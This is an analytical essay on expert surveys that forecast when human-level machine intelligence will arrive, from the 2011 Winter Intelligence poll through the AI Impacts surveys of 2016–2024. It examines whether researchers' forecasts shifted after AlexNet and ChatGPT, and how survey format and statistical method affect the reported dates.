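In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) report results from the Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. They asked attendees when a machine would be able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This standard is more demanding than the Turing test, and the dates were later than at AGI-09, especially the 90% date, which was 2150 rather than 2075. Half of the 50% dates fell between 2040 and 2080, and the latest was 3050.

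Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents which milestone would make them expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Nine of the 24 listed answers mention an animal, such as a machine as intelligent as a rat or a complete simulation of a monkey's brain. Others mention a toddler's intelligence or winning a formal debate. Only one involves recognizing objects, and it is much harder than labeling photographs, because the machine would have to pick out particular chairs or parking spaces from a jumble without first being told what to look for. None mentions speech recognition. So even these respondents, who had thought about human-level AI more than most people, didn't name results like those of 2011 and 2012 as a sign that it was close.

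They were not especially good at judging the near future of AI either. The questionnaire asked whether IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median answer was a 64.5% chance, and Watson won. The forecast correctly favored Watson, but it shows considerable doubt about an imminent contest between an existing machine and two known opponents.

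Kruel's interviews produced the earliest median, 2035, but he also set a lower bar. An AI only had to match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also told people to assume favorable political and economic conditions. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 20 people gave dates for all three probabilities. Of the 27 whose answers were detailed enough to use in a collection of forecasts, 10 worked on general AI and 13 on other kinds of AI. The group was therefore more like ordinary AI researchers than the AGI-09 group was, though Kruel chose whom to approach and published most of the interviews on LessWrong, a website whose readers took human-level AI seriously.

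### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent 549 invitations and received 170 replies (31%). The median dates for high-level machine intelligence were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Only one of the four groups surveyed had a 50% median as early as 2040, the date often quoted as the experts' forecast. Participants in the general-AI conferences replied at a much higher rate than the others and supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so they had a large influence on the overall median. The average of the four groups' 50% medians is 2047.

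Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the events that the first two groups attended, which helps explain those groups' higher response rates. Most of the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors didn't know them. In these two groups, the people who ignored the questionnaire may have had different views from those who answered it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, and he called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. To find out whether he was typical of those who had not replied, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them and pressed them to respond. Only three did. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than that group's median, whereas skeptics would be expected to give later ones. But the other 25 still refused,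 and they may have been the skeptics.

The medians also leave out people who answered "never": seven of 170 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. This has little effect on the 50% median, but it makes the overall 90% median look noticeably more optimistic than the group was.

The most-cited authors are the best group for a comparison. In a review of the evidence on when AI might arrive, Muehlhauser (2016) judged their survey to be the only one in which most respondents were AI scientists, were not enthusiasts for human-level AI, and had been selected by an objective rule. AI Impacts' widely used list gives the wrong median for this group. It has 2040, with 10% and 90% dates of 2022 and 2075, but these are the figures for all four groups together. The correct median is 2050, with 10% and 90% dates of 2024 and 2070. Using the list's median would overstate the move towards later dates after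 2013 by ten years.

The most-cited authors weren't typical of the people behind the breakthroughs, though. Müller and Bostrom ranked them by citations over all years and describe them as senior and older than the average academic. Most had presumably made their names with other methods, because neural networks had been out of favor for so long.

#### Before or after?

The poll took place during the breakthroughs, but as a measure of opinion it belongs with the earlier surveys, because the form is dated September 2012, before Krizhevsky's talk in Florence. Among the things that made AlexNet possible, 39.6% of respondents chose neural networks, 37.3% chose faster hardware and 35.5% chose large datasets. Almost as many, 32.5%, chose methods that nobody had yet discovered.

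Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference in enthusiasm for neural networks between the philosophers and theorists who answered in November 2012 and the most-cited authors who answered in May 2013. If AlexNet had been changing minds quickly, the later group should have been keener. The groups were small and very different, so the comparison could have missed a modest shift, but probably not a large one.

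They also found no relevant connection between the methods people favored and the dates they gave. Respondents who thought neural networks were important did not expect HLMI noticeably sooner than those who didn't. This bears on the argument that AlexNet should have moved forecasts to earlier dates, because it suggests that a researcher could have come to believe in neural networks that winter without changing their date.

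In a comment reproduced in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent compared the prospects of HLMI with the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanizing mathematics, which was much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935. Between those dates, Kurt Gödel proved that no formal system of the kind Hilbert wanted could settle every question in arithmetic. The respondent didn't think Gödel's theorem ruled out AI, but cited it to show how deeper understanding can reveal a barrier to progress that had seemed unstoppable. Someone with this worry could still hesitate to choose an earlier date after years of falling error rates.

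#### How much drift to expect

The most-cited authors' 10% and 90% dates give a rough estimate of how much later the median would move just because time passed. Suppose the group were a single forecaster who, in mid-2013, gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving in the 11 years to 2024 and a 40% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2070, spread evenly within each period. The chance of HLMI arriving in the first three years would be about 2.7%. If it didn't arrive, the new median would be the date by which the original forecast reached 51.4%, halfway between 2.7% and 100%. The original forecast rises by two percentage points a year after 2050, so that date is about eight months after the old median.

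So if someone had asked this group again in 2016, a median of 2051 would have meant that its forecast was roughly unchanged. A much later median would have suggested that the group had become more pessimistic.

### Hanson's poll on past progress

Hanson asked experts how far their own subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. He tried to avoid asking for dates because experts know more about what has already happened in their subfield than about what will happen in the whole of AI.

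In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that AI work related to probability, the area he knew best, had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. From 2012 he asked other experts he met, about 15 according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, to make the same estimate for their own subfields. These included language processing, analogical reasoning and knowledge representation (how a program can store facts and reason with them). Around half of the answers were between 5 and 10%. Apart from subfields that had already reached human level, only one answer was 10% or more. Six people also commented on the pace, and only one saw any acceleration. That person worked in the slowest-moving subfield, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

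Simple arithmetic turns these answers into centuries. If a subfield covers a share p of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same speed, the time it still needs is

20 × (1 − p) / p years

That is 180 years for a subfield that has covered 10% and 380 years for one that has covered 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away. In the surveys that asked when it would have a 50% chance of arriving, the median answers were 23 to 39 years away.

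The result depends heavily on the assumption of constant speed. If the speed instead doubles every twenty years, a subfield that covered 10% of the distance in the last twenty years will cover 20% in the next twenty and 40% in the twenty after that, for a total of 70%. It will finish less than eight years later, after about 48 years instead of 180. A subfield that started with 5% will need about 66 years instead of 380. A researcher could therefore accept Hanson's estimate of past progress and still forecast a date near 2060.

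AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* considers several reasons for the gap. Researchers may not count steady exponential growth as acceleration, or they may have good reason to expect faster progress than in the past. They may also expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce human-level AI even if the rest lag behind, whereas Hanson's calculation assumes that most subfields must reach human level. The percentage of the distance to human level covered so far is also hard to estimate when nobody knows what work remains.

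Hanson polled only a few people he happened to meet, so his estimate of centuries deserves little weight as a forecast. His poll is more interesting as a record of how the field looked to people with twenty years' experience in it. Most of them remembered slow, steady progress without acceleration, which roughly matches the ImageNet contest results before 2012.

### How firm is the baseline?

The surveys from 2009 to 2013 that asked for a 50% date received 246 replies, some from people who answered more than once. Of these, 128 came from participants in conferences on general AI or human-level machine intelligence. Only 55 came from the two groups that Müller and Bostrom chose for their work in AI as a whole, the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. Both groups gave a median 50% date of 2050.

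That agreement is reassuring, but the samples are small. Even if the 29 most-cited authors who replied were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for their median would run from the ninth-earliest answer to the ninth-latest. Müller and Bostrom's paper doesn't give those two dates, but the middle half of the answers at the Winter Intelligence conference covered forty years, so the margin for the most-cited authors could easily be twenty years or more. A later survey with a median of 2060 would not be clearly different.

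Muehlhauser suspects that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it 10 to 50 years away, because less than 10 seems too soon when nobody knows how to build it and more than 50 seems overconfident. Looking at a chart of past forecasts, he estimated that the median forecast date had moved about one year later with each passing year. If he is right, many respondents in 2012 were giving the kind of date people give when they don't know, and would have given much the same one with or without AlexNet.

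There is no earlier median forecast for machine-learning researchers, the group that AI Impacts surveyed in 2016. Some of them probably belonged to the Greek association or were among the most-cited authors, but nobody reported their answers separately. Testing whether this group became more pessimistic after 2012 therefore means comparing its 2016 answers with other people's earlier forecasts.

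## What did surveys after 2013 find?

In May and June 2016, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. AI Impacts told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and asked when there would be HLMI, which in this survey meant unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, 45 years after the survey.

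### From 2061 to 2047

In autumn 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. About a fifth replied, and 289 gave usable forecasts of when HLMI would arrive. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, but the definition was easier to meet than the one used in 2016. Machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues kept the 2016 definition for a separate group of people who had answered the first survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of Zhang and colleagues' data isn't directly comparable with its own because they reworded many questions.

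In summer 2022, AI Impacts surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors again with almost the same questions as in 2016, and 738 people responded. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a forecast of 2059 for HLMI, 37 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains that small code changes and better data cleaning later moved the date to 2060. The 2060 date is the better one to compare with the 2023 survey, because AI Impacts had made these corrections by then.

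For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to authors from six leading publication venues instead of two and offered them $50 each. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. The HLMI question went to a random subset, and the 1,714 answers gave a combined date of 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | What the machines must do | 50% date | Years remaining |
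|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 authors from the same two conferences | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid person | 2060 | 41 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |

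The fourth ESPAI, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That summary gives no date for HLMI, so it can't extend the table.

People have described the change between 2016 and 2022 in two ways. Grace wrote that the wait had become about eight years shorter, whereas Grace and colleagues later wrote that the date had moved only one year earlier. These statements are compatible, since the first counts years remaining and the second compares dates. (The correction from 2059 to 2060 accounts for the odd year.)

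But neither figure shows how much more optimistic the forecasts had become, because the median date would have moved later simply as time passed. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within seven years and a 50% chance within 38. If the chance were the same every year, a forecast with the same median would reach a cumulative chance of 10% in just under six years. The actual figure of seven years is fairly close, so the median should move about one year later for each year that passes. If the 2016 forecast had a similar shape, its median would have moved from 2061 to about 2067 by 2022 without new information. The actual median was 2060, which suggests a modest turn towards optimism. The change in the following year was much larger, with the median moving from 2060 to 2047, whereas the passage of time alone would have moved it to 2061.

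The large change came more than a decade after AlexNet. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and then GPT-4, a much more capable language model, and competitors released their own chatbots. The surveys can't prove that these releases caused the change, but they show no comparable change between 2016 and 2022, although AI was improving throughout that period.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, most researchers also said their area of AI had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. Hardly anyone in Hanson's earlier poll had noticed any acceleration. But Hanson asked people to look back over twenty years, whereas half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less and so were comparing two recent periods within the deep-learning era.

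### Setting 2016 beside 2012 and 2013

At face value, the 2016 forecast was far more pessimistic than the forecasts from around the time of AlexNet. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom had found an overall median of 2040, 21 years earlier than the 2016 survey's date. The most-cited AI authors make the best comparison, and their median was 2050, 11 years earlier. Passing time would explain only about eight months of that 11-year difference.

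Some of the gap comes from the format of the question. Müller and Bostrom gave people a probability and asked for a year. AI Impacts did the same with half of its respondents, a format it calls "fixed probabilities". It gave the other half a number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40, and asked for the probability of HLMI within that time, a format it calls "fixed years". It weights the two halves equally in its combined forecast.

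The fixed-years format produces much later dates than the fixed-probabilities format, although both ask about the same beliefs and should produce the same dates. In 2016, people asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30% (Levermore 2023). In 2022, the combined forecast was 29 years with fixed probabilities and 46 years with fixed years. In 2023, it was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years.

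The gap was 17 years both times, which is larger than the difference between the 2016 survey and the poll of the most-cited authors. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, but for comparisons over time it matters more to keep the mix of formats the same, as AI Impacts has done. The format can't have caused the turn towards optimism in 2023, because the wait became 12 years shorter in both formats.

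A fair comparison of Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll with the ESPAI surveys would include only the ESPAI respondents who answered in Müller and Bostrom's format, and would use the median answer, as Müller and Bostrom did. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 survey data, includes that year's raw answers.

| Respondents | What the machine must do | Middle answer for a 50% chance | Years remaining |
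|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 or 28 |
| The most-cited AI authors among them, 2013 | The same | 2050 | 37 |
| ESPAI 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2056 | 40 |
| ESPAI 2023 | As in 2016 | 2043 | 20 |

This reduces the gap between the most-cited authors and the 2016 respondents from 11 years to six, or a little over five after allowing for the passage of time. So few of the most-cited authors replied that a five-year gap isn't good evidence that the two groups disagreed. The gap from the overall median of 2040 is still 16 years, but general-AI enthusiasts strongly influenced that median.

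The fixed-years answers can't be compared with the earlier poll, but their median probability of HLMI within 40 years rose from 30% in 2016 to 50% in 2023. A forecaster who gave HLMI the same chance of arriving every year, and learned nothing new between the surveys, would have answered 30% both times.

### A harder standard, and an odd result about jobs

The remaining five years also reflect the change in definition from most professions to every task. Machines that meet AI Impacts' standard also meet Müller and Bostrom's. So if the 2016 respondents were consistent, they would have given 2056 at the latest for Müller and Bostrom's version of HLMI, and probably an earlier date.

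It is hard to say how much earlier the easier standard should make the forecasts. A researcher might think that the last few tasks will take decades longer than the rest, or that machines will soon do everything once they can do most professions. The 2019 survey suggests that the wording made little difference, since its easier standard produced nearly the same date as in 2016. But the easier standard may have moved the forecast earlier while researchers were becoming more pessimistic, so that the two effects cancelled out. The surveys didn't test both definitions on comparable groups at the same time, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

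AI Impacts did run such a test with two other questions, and the result is a reason for caution when comparing surveys. In 2023 it asked 774 people about the full automation of labor, which covers every occupation, instead of HLMI, which covers every task. Their combined 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI. In 2022 the date for full automation was 2164, more than a century after the one for HLMI.

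This is strange because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why any occupation would need a person for another 69 years. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions.

Grace and colleagues consider several explanations but don't settle on one. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so people asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. People may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work. Or they may have estimated when employers would replace their workers, although they were asked to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

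The order of the questions may also matter. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such an occupation might have made a distant date seem more natural. People who received the HLMI question didn't have to do this first.

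Opinions about full automation were also unusually far apart. Adamczewski reports that people who had to name a year for a 50% chance gave a median of 70 years, but the middle 70% of their answers ran from 20 to 200 years. He also finds that the probabilities given for 2080 form two large clusters, one near zero and the other near one, so the date of 2116 lies between them and represents neither very well.

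Forecasts for both HLMI and full automation moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, so the turn towards optimism doesn't depend on which question is used. The full-automation forecast moved 48 years earlier, a change that Grace and colleagues found statistically significant among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. The choice of question matters much more in comparisons with other surveys. The HLMI answers from the 2023 survey suggest that AI researchers had become more optimistic in the decade since Müller and Bostrom's survey, but comparing the 2116 date for full automation with Müller and Bostrom's 2050 would make them look 66 years more pessimistic.

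### How the arithmetic changes the date

AI Impacts calculates the "combined forecast" from three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent supplies. Someone might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a type of smooth curve, to these three points to estimate the person's probability for every year in between and afterwards. It then averages everyone's probabilities year by year and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

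Averaging gives a lot of weight to confident people. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 35%, their average is 55%, so the group's 50% date comes before 2050. Their median is 40%, which puts the date after 2050. Both are reasonable summaries.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues also fit a gamma curve to each person's answers, but they build the group's curve from the median of each of the two numbers that determine a curve's shape, partly because extreme answers affect this method less. Applying it to the same 2016 answers moved the date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058, so they describe the change between 2016 and 2019 as a move from 2058 to 2060. Comparing their 2060 with AI Impacts' 2061 for the 2016 survey would make the forecast appear to move one year earlier instead of two years later.

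The gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. Adamczewski found that one respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curve with a more flexible one that matches every answer exactly, which hardly changed the combined results. Using medians instead of averages makes a larger difference, especially to the early and late parts of the forecast, but he has very low confidence that medians are better.

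His reanalysis therefore does not change the series. Using AI Impacts' own method, he gets the same 2047 date for HLMI, and 2110 instead of 2116 for full automation. His larger objection is to reporting HLMI alone. He thinks the two questions should count as two versions of one question, and he finds that the HLMI result has received far more publicity than the much later full-automation result. When he combines the answers to both questions, using medians and his more flexible curves, the 50% date is 2073.

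That may well be a fairer headline for 2023, since nobody knows which version reflects people's real opinions. But Adamczewski recalculated only the 2023 survey, so putting his 2073 after the 2061 from 2016 would make researchers seem to have become much more pessimistic. Every comparison that keeps the question and the method constant shows them becoming more optimistic between 2022 and 2023.

### Nearer milestones

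Between 2016 and 2019, researchers' forecast for HLMI barely changed, but they came to expect some narrower achievements sooner. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list by 2059. In 2019 they gave the same chance by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent advances in language models may explain the change. They also found that researchers had become more optimistic about AI assembling LEGO sets and composing hit songs.

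These answers can be consistent. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last and most difficult one. A researcher who
expects robots to be unable to do electrical wiring until 2060 needn't change that date when a program learns to write novels. AlexNet could likewise have impressed researchers without changing their dates for HLMI.

It doesn't explain why the pattern reversed between 2022 and 2023, however. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, for an average change of only one year, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers evidently don't forecast HLMI by adding up progress on separate tasks. They may rely more on a general impression of how quickly AI is advancing, which ChatGPT could have changed without changing their forecasts for tasks such as folding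 laundry.

Answers within a single survey are also hard to reconcile. The 2023 list included 39 tasks, some of which AI Impacts had chosen because they were very difficult. Respondents expected the last of these, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, to be 27 years away, but they expected full automation of labor to be 93 years away. So they were either imagining much harder work than anything on the list or answering the question about jobs in a different frame of mind.

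#### How accurate were the 2016 forecasts?

Some of the milestone forecasts from 2016 can now be checked. In February 2023 Levermore judged that AI had accomplished ten of the 32 tasks. He estimates that researchers had expected about nine to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey. He then allowed another year for the work, because AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year.

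The forecasts were less accurate for individual tasks than for the total. Eight of the tasks had a median forecast date within the five and a half years, but AI had accomplished only four of them. It had failed, for example, to win at *Angry Birds* or to fold laundry as well as a person. But it had accomplished six tasks that researchers had expected to take ten years, such as writing good Python code and transcribing speech as well as people do. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

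Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.2 times as long (0.25) or to come 1.2 times sooner (0.24), so they were neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic overall. However, Levermore calls some of his judgments subjective, and he had few forecasts to score.

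On the milestones that can be scored, researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted the next few years of progress fairly well, yet they still placed HLMI 45 years away. This suggests that their late date for HLMI wasn't due to a failure to notice how quickly deep learning was improving.

Their forecasts for more distant milestones now look far too late. In 2016, researchers who had to name a year gave AI a 50% chance of producing and proving theorems for leading mathematics journals by 2066. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2045. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this with what happened. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to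 one of the Millennium problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Researchers had been especially wrong about how long mathematics would take to automate. In 2023, AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and more answers fell into the category of computer and mathematical jobs than into any other.

Todd finds that AI experts also underestimated progress more generally over the 18 months before October 2026, though by less than the public did. Levermore's roughly balanced result may therefore apply only to the period he examined. Most of the 2016 forecasts hadn't come due by February 2023, and those with the longest horizons were the most likely to prove far too late.

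The forecast date for proving theorems moved about two decades earlier between 2016 and 2023, even though the 2023 figure includes the format that produces later dates. It was still nearly twenty years too late. The errors that became visible in 2026 therefore show that researchers had not moved their dates nearly far enough, but they don't show that researchers had grown more pessimistic after 2012.

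### Why reviewers disagree about the direction

*Forecasting AI Progress* includes a short review of 19 surveys, starting with the one from 1972. It concludes that most combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but that since 2016 they have moved later, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. In a review from the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that forecasts have moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

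The two reviews' conclusions are compatible because they cover different periods. Zhang and colleagues published theirs in June 2022, two months before AI Impacts released its results for that year and more than a year before the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues describe the previous five years, a period that begins around 2021, after the apparent move to later dates, and includes the sharp change in 2023.

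The evidence for the earlier review's conclusion is weaker. The review's two ranges come from surveys that differ in their respondents, formats and, as it notes, definitions. When Zhang and colleagues compared their new sample with the 2016 respondents, using the same method for both, they found no significant difference and described the forecasts as stable. The paper's review of other surveys and its own results therefore support different claims about the years after 2016.

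Sarma and colleagues have a better comparison for their claim, because AI Impacts kept its questions almost unchanged between surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites this consistency as a strength of the series, and Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues in 2023 had no notable effect on opinion. But the RAND summary's only evidence from expert surveys is the change from 2022 to 2023, which doesn't show that experts had been moving their dates earlier throughout the deep-learning period.

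Sarma and colleagues also treat the agreement between surveys, markets and models as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent, but the methods are only partly independent. Researchers and market forecasters both saw ChatGPT and can read the same models of computing power, so they may have changed their minds for the same reasons. Their agreement is good evidence that opinion moved in the 2020s, but much weaker evidence that the new dates are correct.

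The RAND summary also describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility for both full automation and HLMI. Some respondents may have considered deployment anyway. If so, the much later date for full automation than for HLMI partly reflects how slowly they expect businesses to change.

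## Did the same people change their forecasts?

Only a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, can show whether individual researchers changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues believe their 2019 survey was the first to do this for AI progress.

### Forty-nine researchers, asked in 2016 and 2019

The researchers wrote to all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Of these, 84 (24%) replied, and 49 gave usable forecasts that could be matched with their earlier ones. Everyone got the 2016 definition of HLMI, which covers every task, and the same question format they had answered in 2016. Of the 49, 27 named years for fixed probabilities and 22 named probabilities for fixed numbers of years.

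| Who and what | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All 49, combined 10% date | 2037 | 2042 |
| All 49, combined 50% date | 2062 | 2076 |
| All 49, combined 90% date | 2105 | 2134 |
| The 27 who named years, median wait for a 50% chance | 47 years | 40 years |
| The 22 who named probabilities, median chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The combined median date moved 14 years later, and the median time remaining grew from 46 to 57 years. Passing time doesn't explain this shift. If the group had thought HLMI equally likely to arrive in any year, the gap between the surveys would have moved the median date a little over three years later. But in 2016 the group gave HLMI only a 0.6% chance of arriving by 2025. A forecaster who held that 2016 forecast and learned only that HLMI had not yet arrived would have moved the median by less than three months.

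These researchers' forecasts were a good deal more pessimistic in 2019 than in 2016, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if the year of the survey made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the 2016 and 2019 curves would still appear about one time in ten.

Results also differed between the two formats. The 22 people who gave probabilities became more pessimistic, and their median fell by more than half. Their answers would have stayed the same if they had assumed a constant yearly chance, and risen if they had assumed a bell curve centered decades ahead. A change this consistent would arise by luck about 3% of the time.

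The 27 people who named years show no such pattern. Between 2016 and 2019, their median wait for a 50% chance got seven years shorter, which moved the date from 2063 to 2059, while their median waits for a 10% and a 90% chance each got three years longer. These differences are consistent with chance. Extreme answers make averages useless here. The average wait for a 90% chance fell from 11,315 years in 2016 to 625 in 2019, and at least one person in 2016 must have named a wait of 11,315 years or more.

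The move to 2076 therefore comes largely from 22 people. With two groups to test, the chance that at least one would show a change as marked as theirs by luck alone is about one in twenty, which is weaker evidence than the 3% for a single group.

The team also asked the panel about narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing Python code. Those who named years gave later dates than in 2016, and the difference was marginally significant. But in 2016 the question was when a leading laboratory could do each task if it chose to, and in 2019 it was when somebody would do it and make it public. People could therefore give later dates in 2019 without having changed their minds.

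The 49 were already slightly more pessimistic in 2016 than the full sample, with a median forecast of 2062 compared with 2058 when analyzed by the same method. People who had taken their first degree in Asia, who gave earlier dates in both surveys, were also less likely to answer again. This affects the level of the panel's forecasts more than the change in them, since the comparison uses the same 49 people in both surveys. It would distort the change only if people who had become more pessimistic were also more willing to reply, which nobody can check.

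The larger problem is that the panel's members gave their first answers more than three and a half years after AlexNet, when nearly every team in the ImageNet contest had already been using deep networks for two years. If AlexNet changed their minds, it probably did so before anyone asked them. If a researcher expected HLMI in 2090 when asked in 2011 but had moved to 2060 by 2016, the panel would record only 2060 as the starting forecast.

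Deep learning progressed rapidly between 2016 and 2019, but the 49 researchers in the panel did not, as a group, become detectably more optimistic. This is evidence against the idea that a few years of rapid progress necessarily lead researchers to forecast earlier dates.

### Shane Legg's 2028

The evidence for 2012 itself has to come from people who published one date beforehand and another later. Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, is the best example. On the last day of 2011, less than a year before AlexNet, he wrote that he was again leaving his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged. His prediction was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. The most likely year was 2025 and the average was 2028, which puts the median at about 2027. In his interview with Kruel, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates.

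Legg's forecast is still 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports an interview in which he said that minimal AGI could be about two years away. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI three to six years after that, covering the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

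If Legg had learned nothing after 2011 except that AGI hadn't arrived, his log-normal curve would have given a median of about 2031 by the start of 2026. The wider spread of dates he gave Kruel would have put the median in the second half of the 2030s. Since he still said 2028, he must have become more optimistic, provided he was still forecasting the same thing.

Legg has not become more pessimistic, but it is hard to say whether he has become more optimistic. In 2011 he wrote only of "human level" AGI, a phrase he told Kruel was rather vague. If he meant a machine that could match a typical person, his target was the same as minimal AGI, and he has become several years more optimistic. If he meant one that could also match the most gifted people, his target was closer to full AGI, which he now expects between 2031 and 2034. That is roughly where the old forecasts would have drifted as time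 passed, so in that case his opinion has barely changed.

He also had little reason to react to AlexNet. In the same post at the end of 2011, he predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language instead of having them programmed in. He already expected the breakthroughs in speech and image recognition, and they arrived early in those eight years. By the end of 2019 researchers had built rudimentary learned versions of all these abilities, but nobody had combined them in one system. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play video games and control a robot arm, came close in 2022.

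His method may have mattered too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) names Legg, Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as pioneers of forecasting AI by estimating how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain, then predicting when computers would have it. A date reached this way depends mainly on how fast hardware improves. AlexNet showed that neural networks could make good use of hardware, but anyone using this method had more or less assumed that already. It didn't show that the hardware would arrive sooner.

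Legg's two statements are also too far apart to show what he thought in between. He might have changed his forecast to 2024 in 2013 and changed it back by 2020, and his two statements would be no different.

### Why there are so few others

Such pairs would be far more useful from researchers who doubted neural networks in 2011, but *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of predictions that begins with Alan Turing's in 1950, doesn't contain one. After 1965, only Elon Musk has entries from two different years, both well after 2012. In May 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, and in November 2023 he expected AI to surpass the smartest human within three years. Kurzweil's three predictions all date from 2001. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who had a lot at stake in AlexNet, don't appear at all, and neither do Hanson or the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

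According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, most of the conventionally famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do generally don't update them. This is partly why it is hard to tell whether the same people changed their forecasts. If a scientist told a journalist in 2010 and again in 2015 that human-level AI was "decades away", the two statements are too vague to show whether the forecast changed.

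Twenty people gave Kruel full sets of dates in his 2011 and 2012 interviews. Asking them the same questions again in 2014 would have produced a small panel of forecasts from before and after AlexNet.

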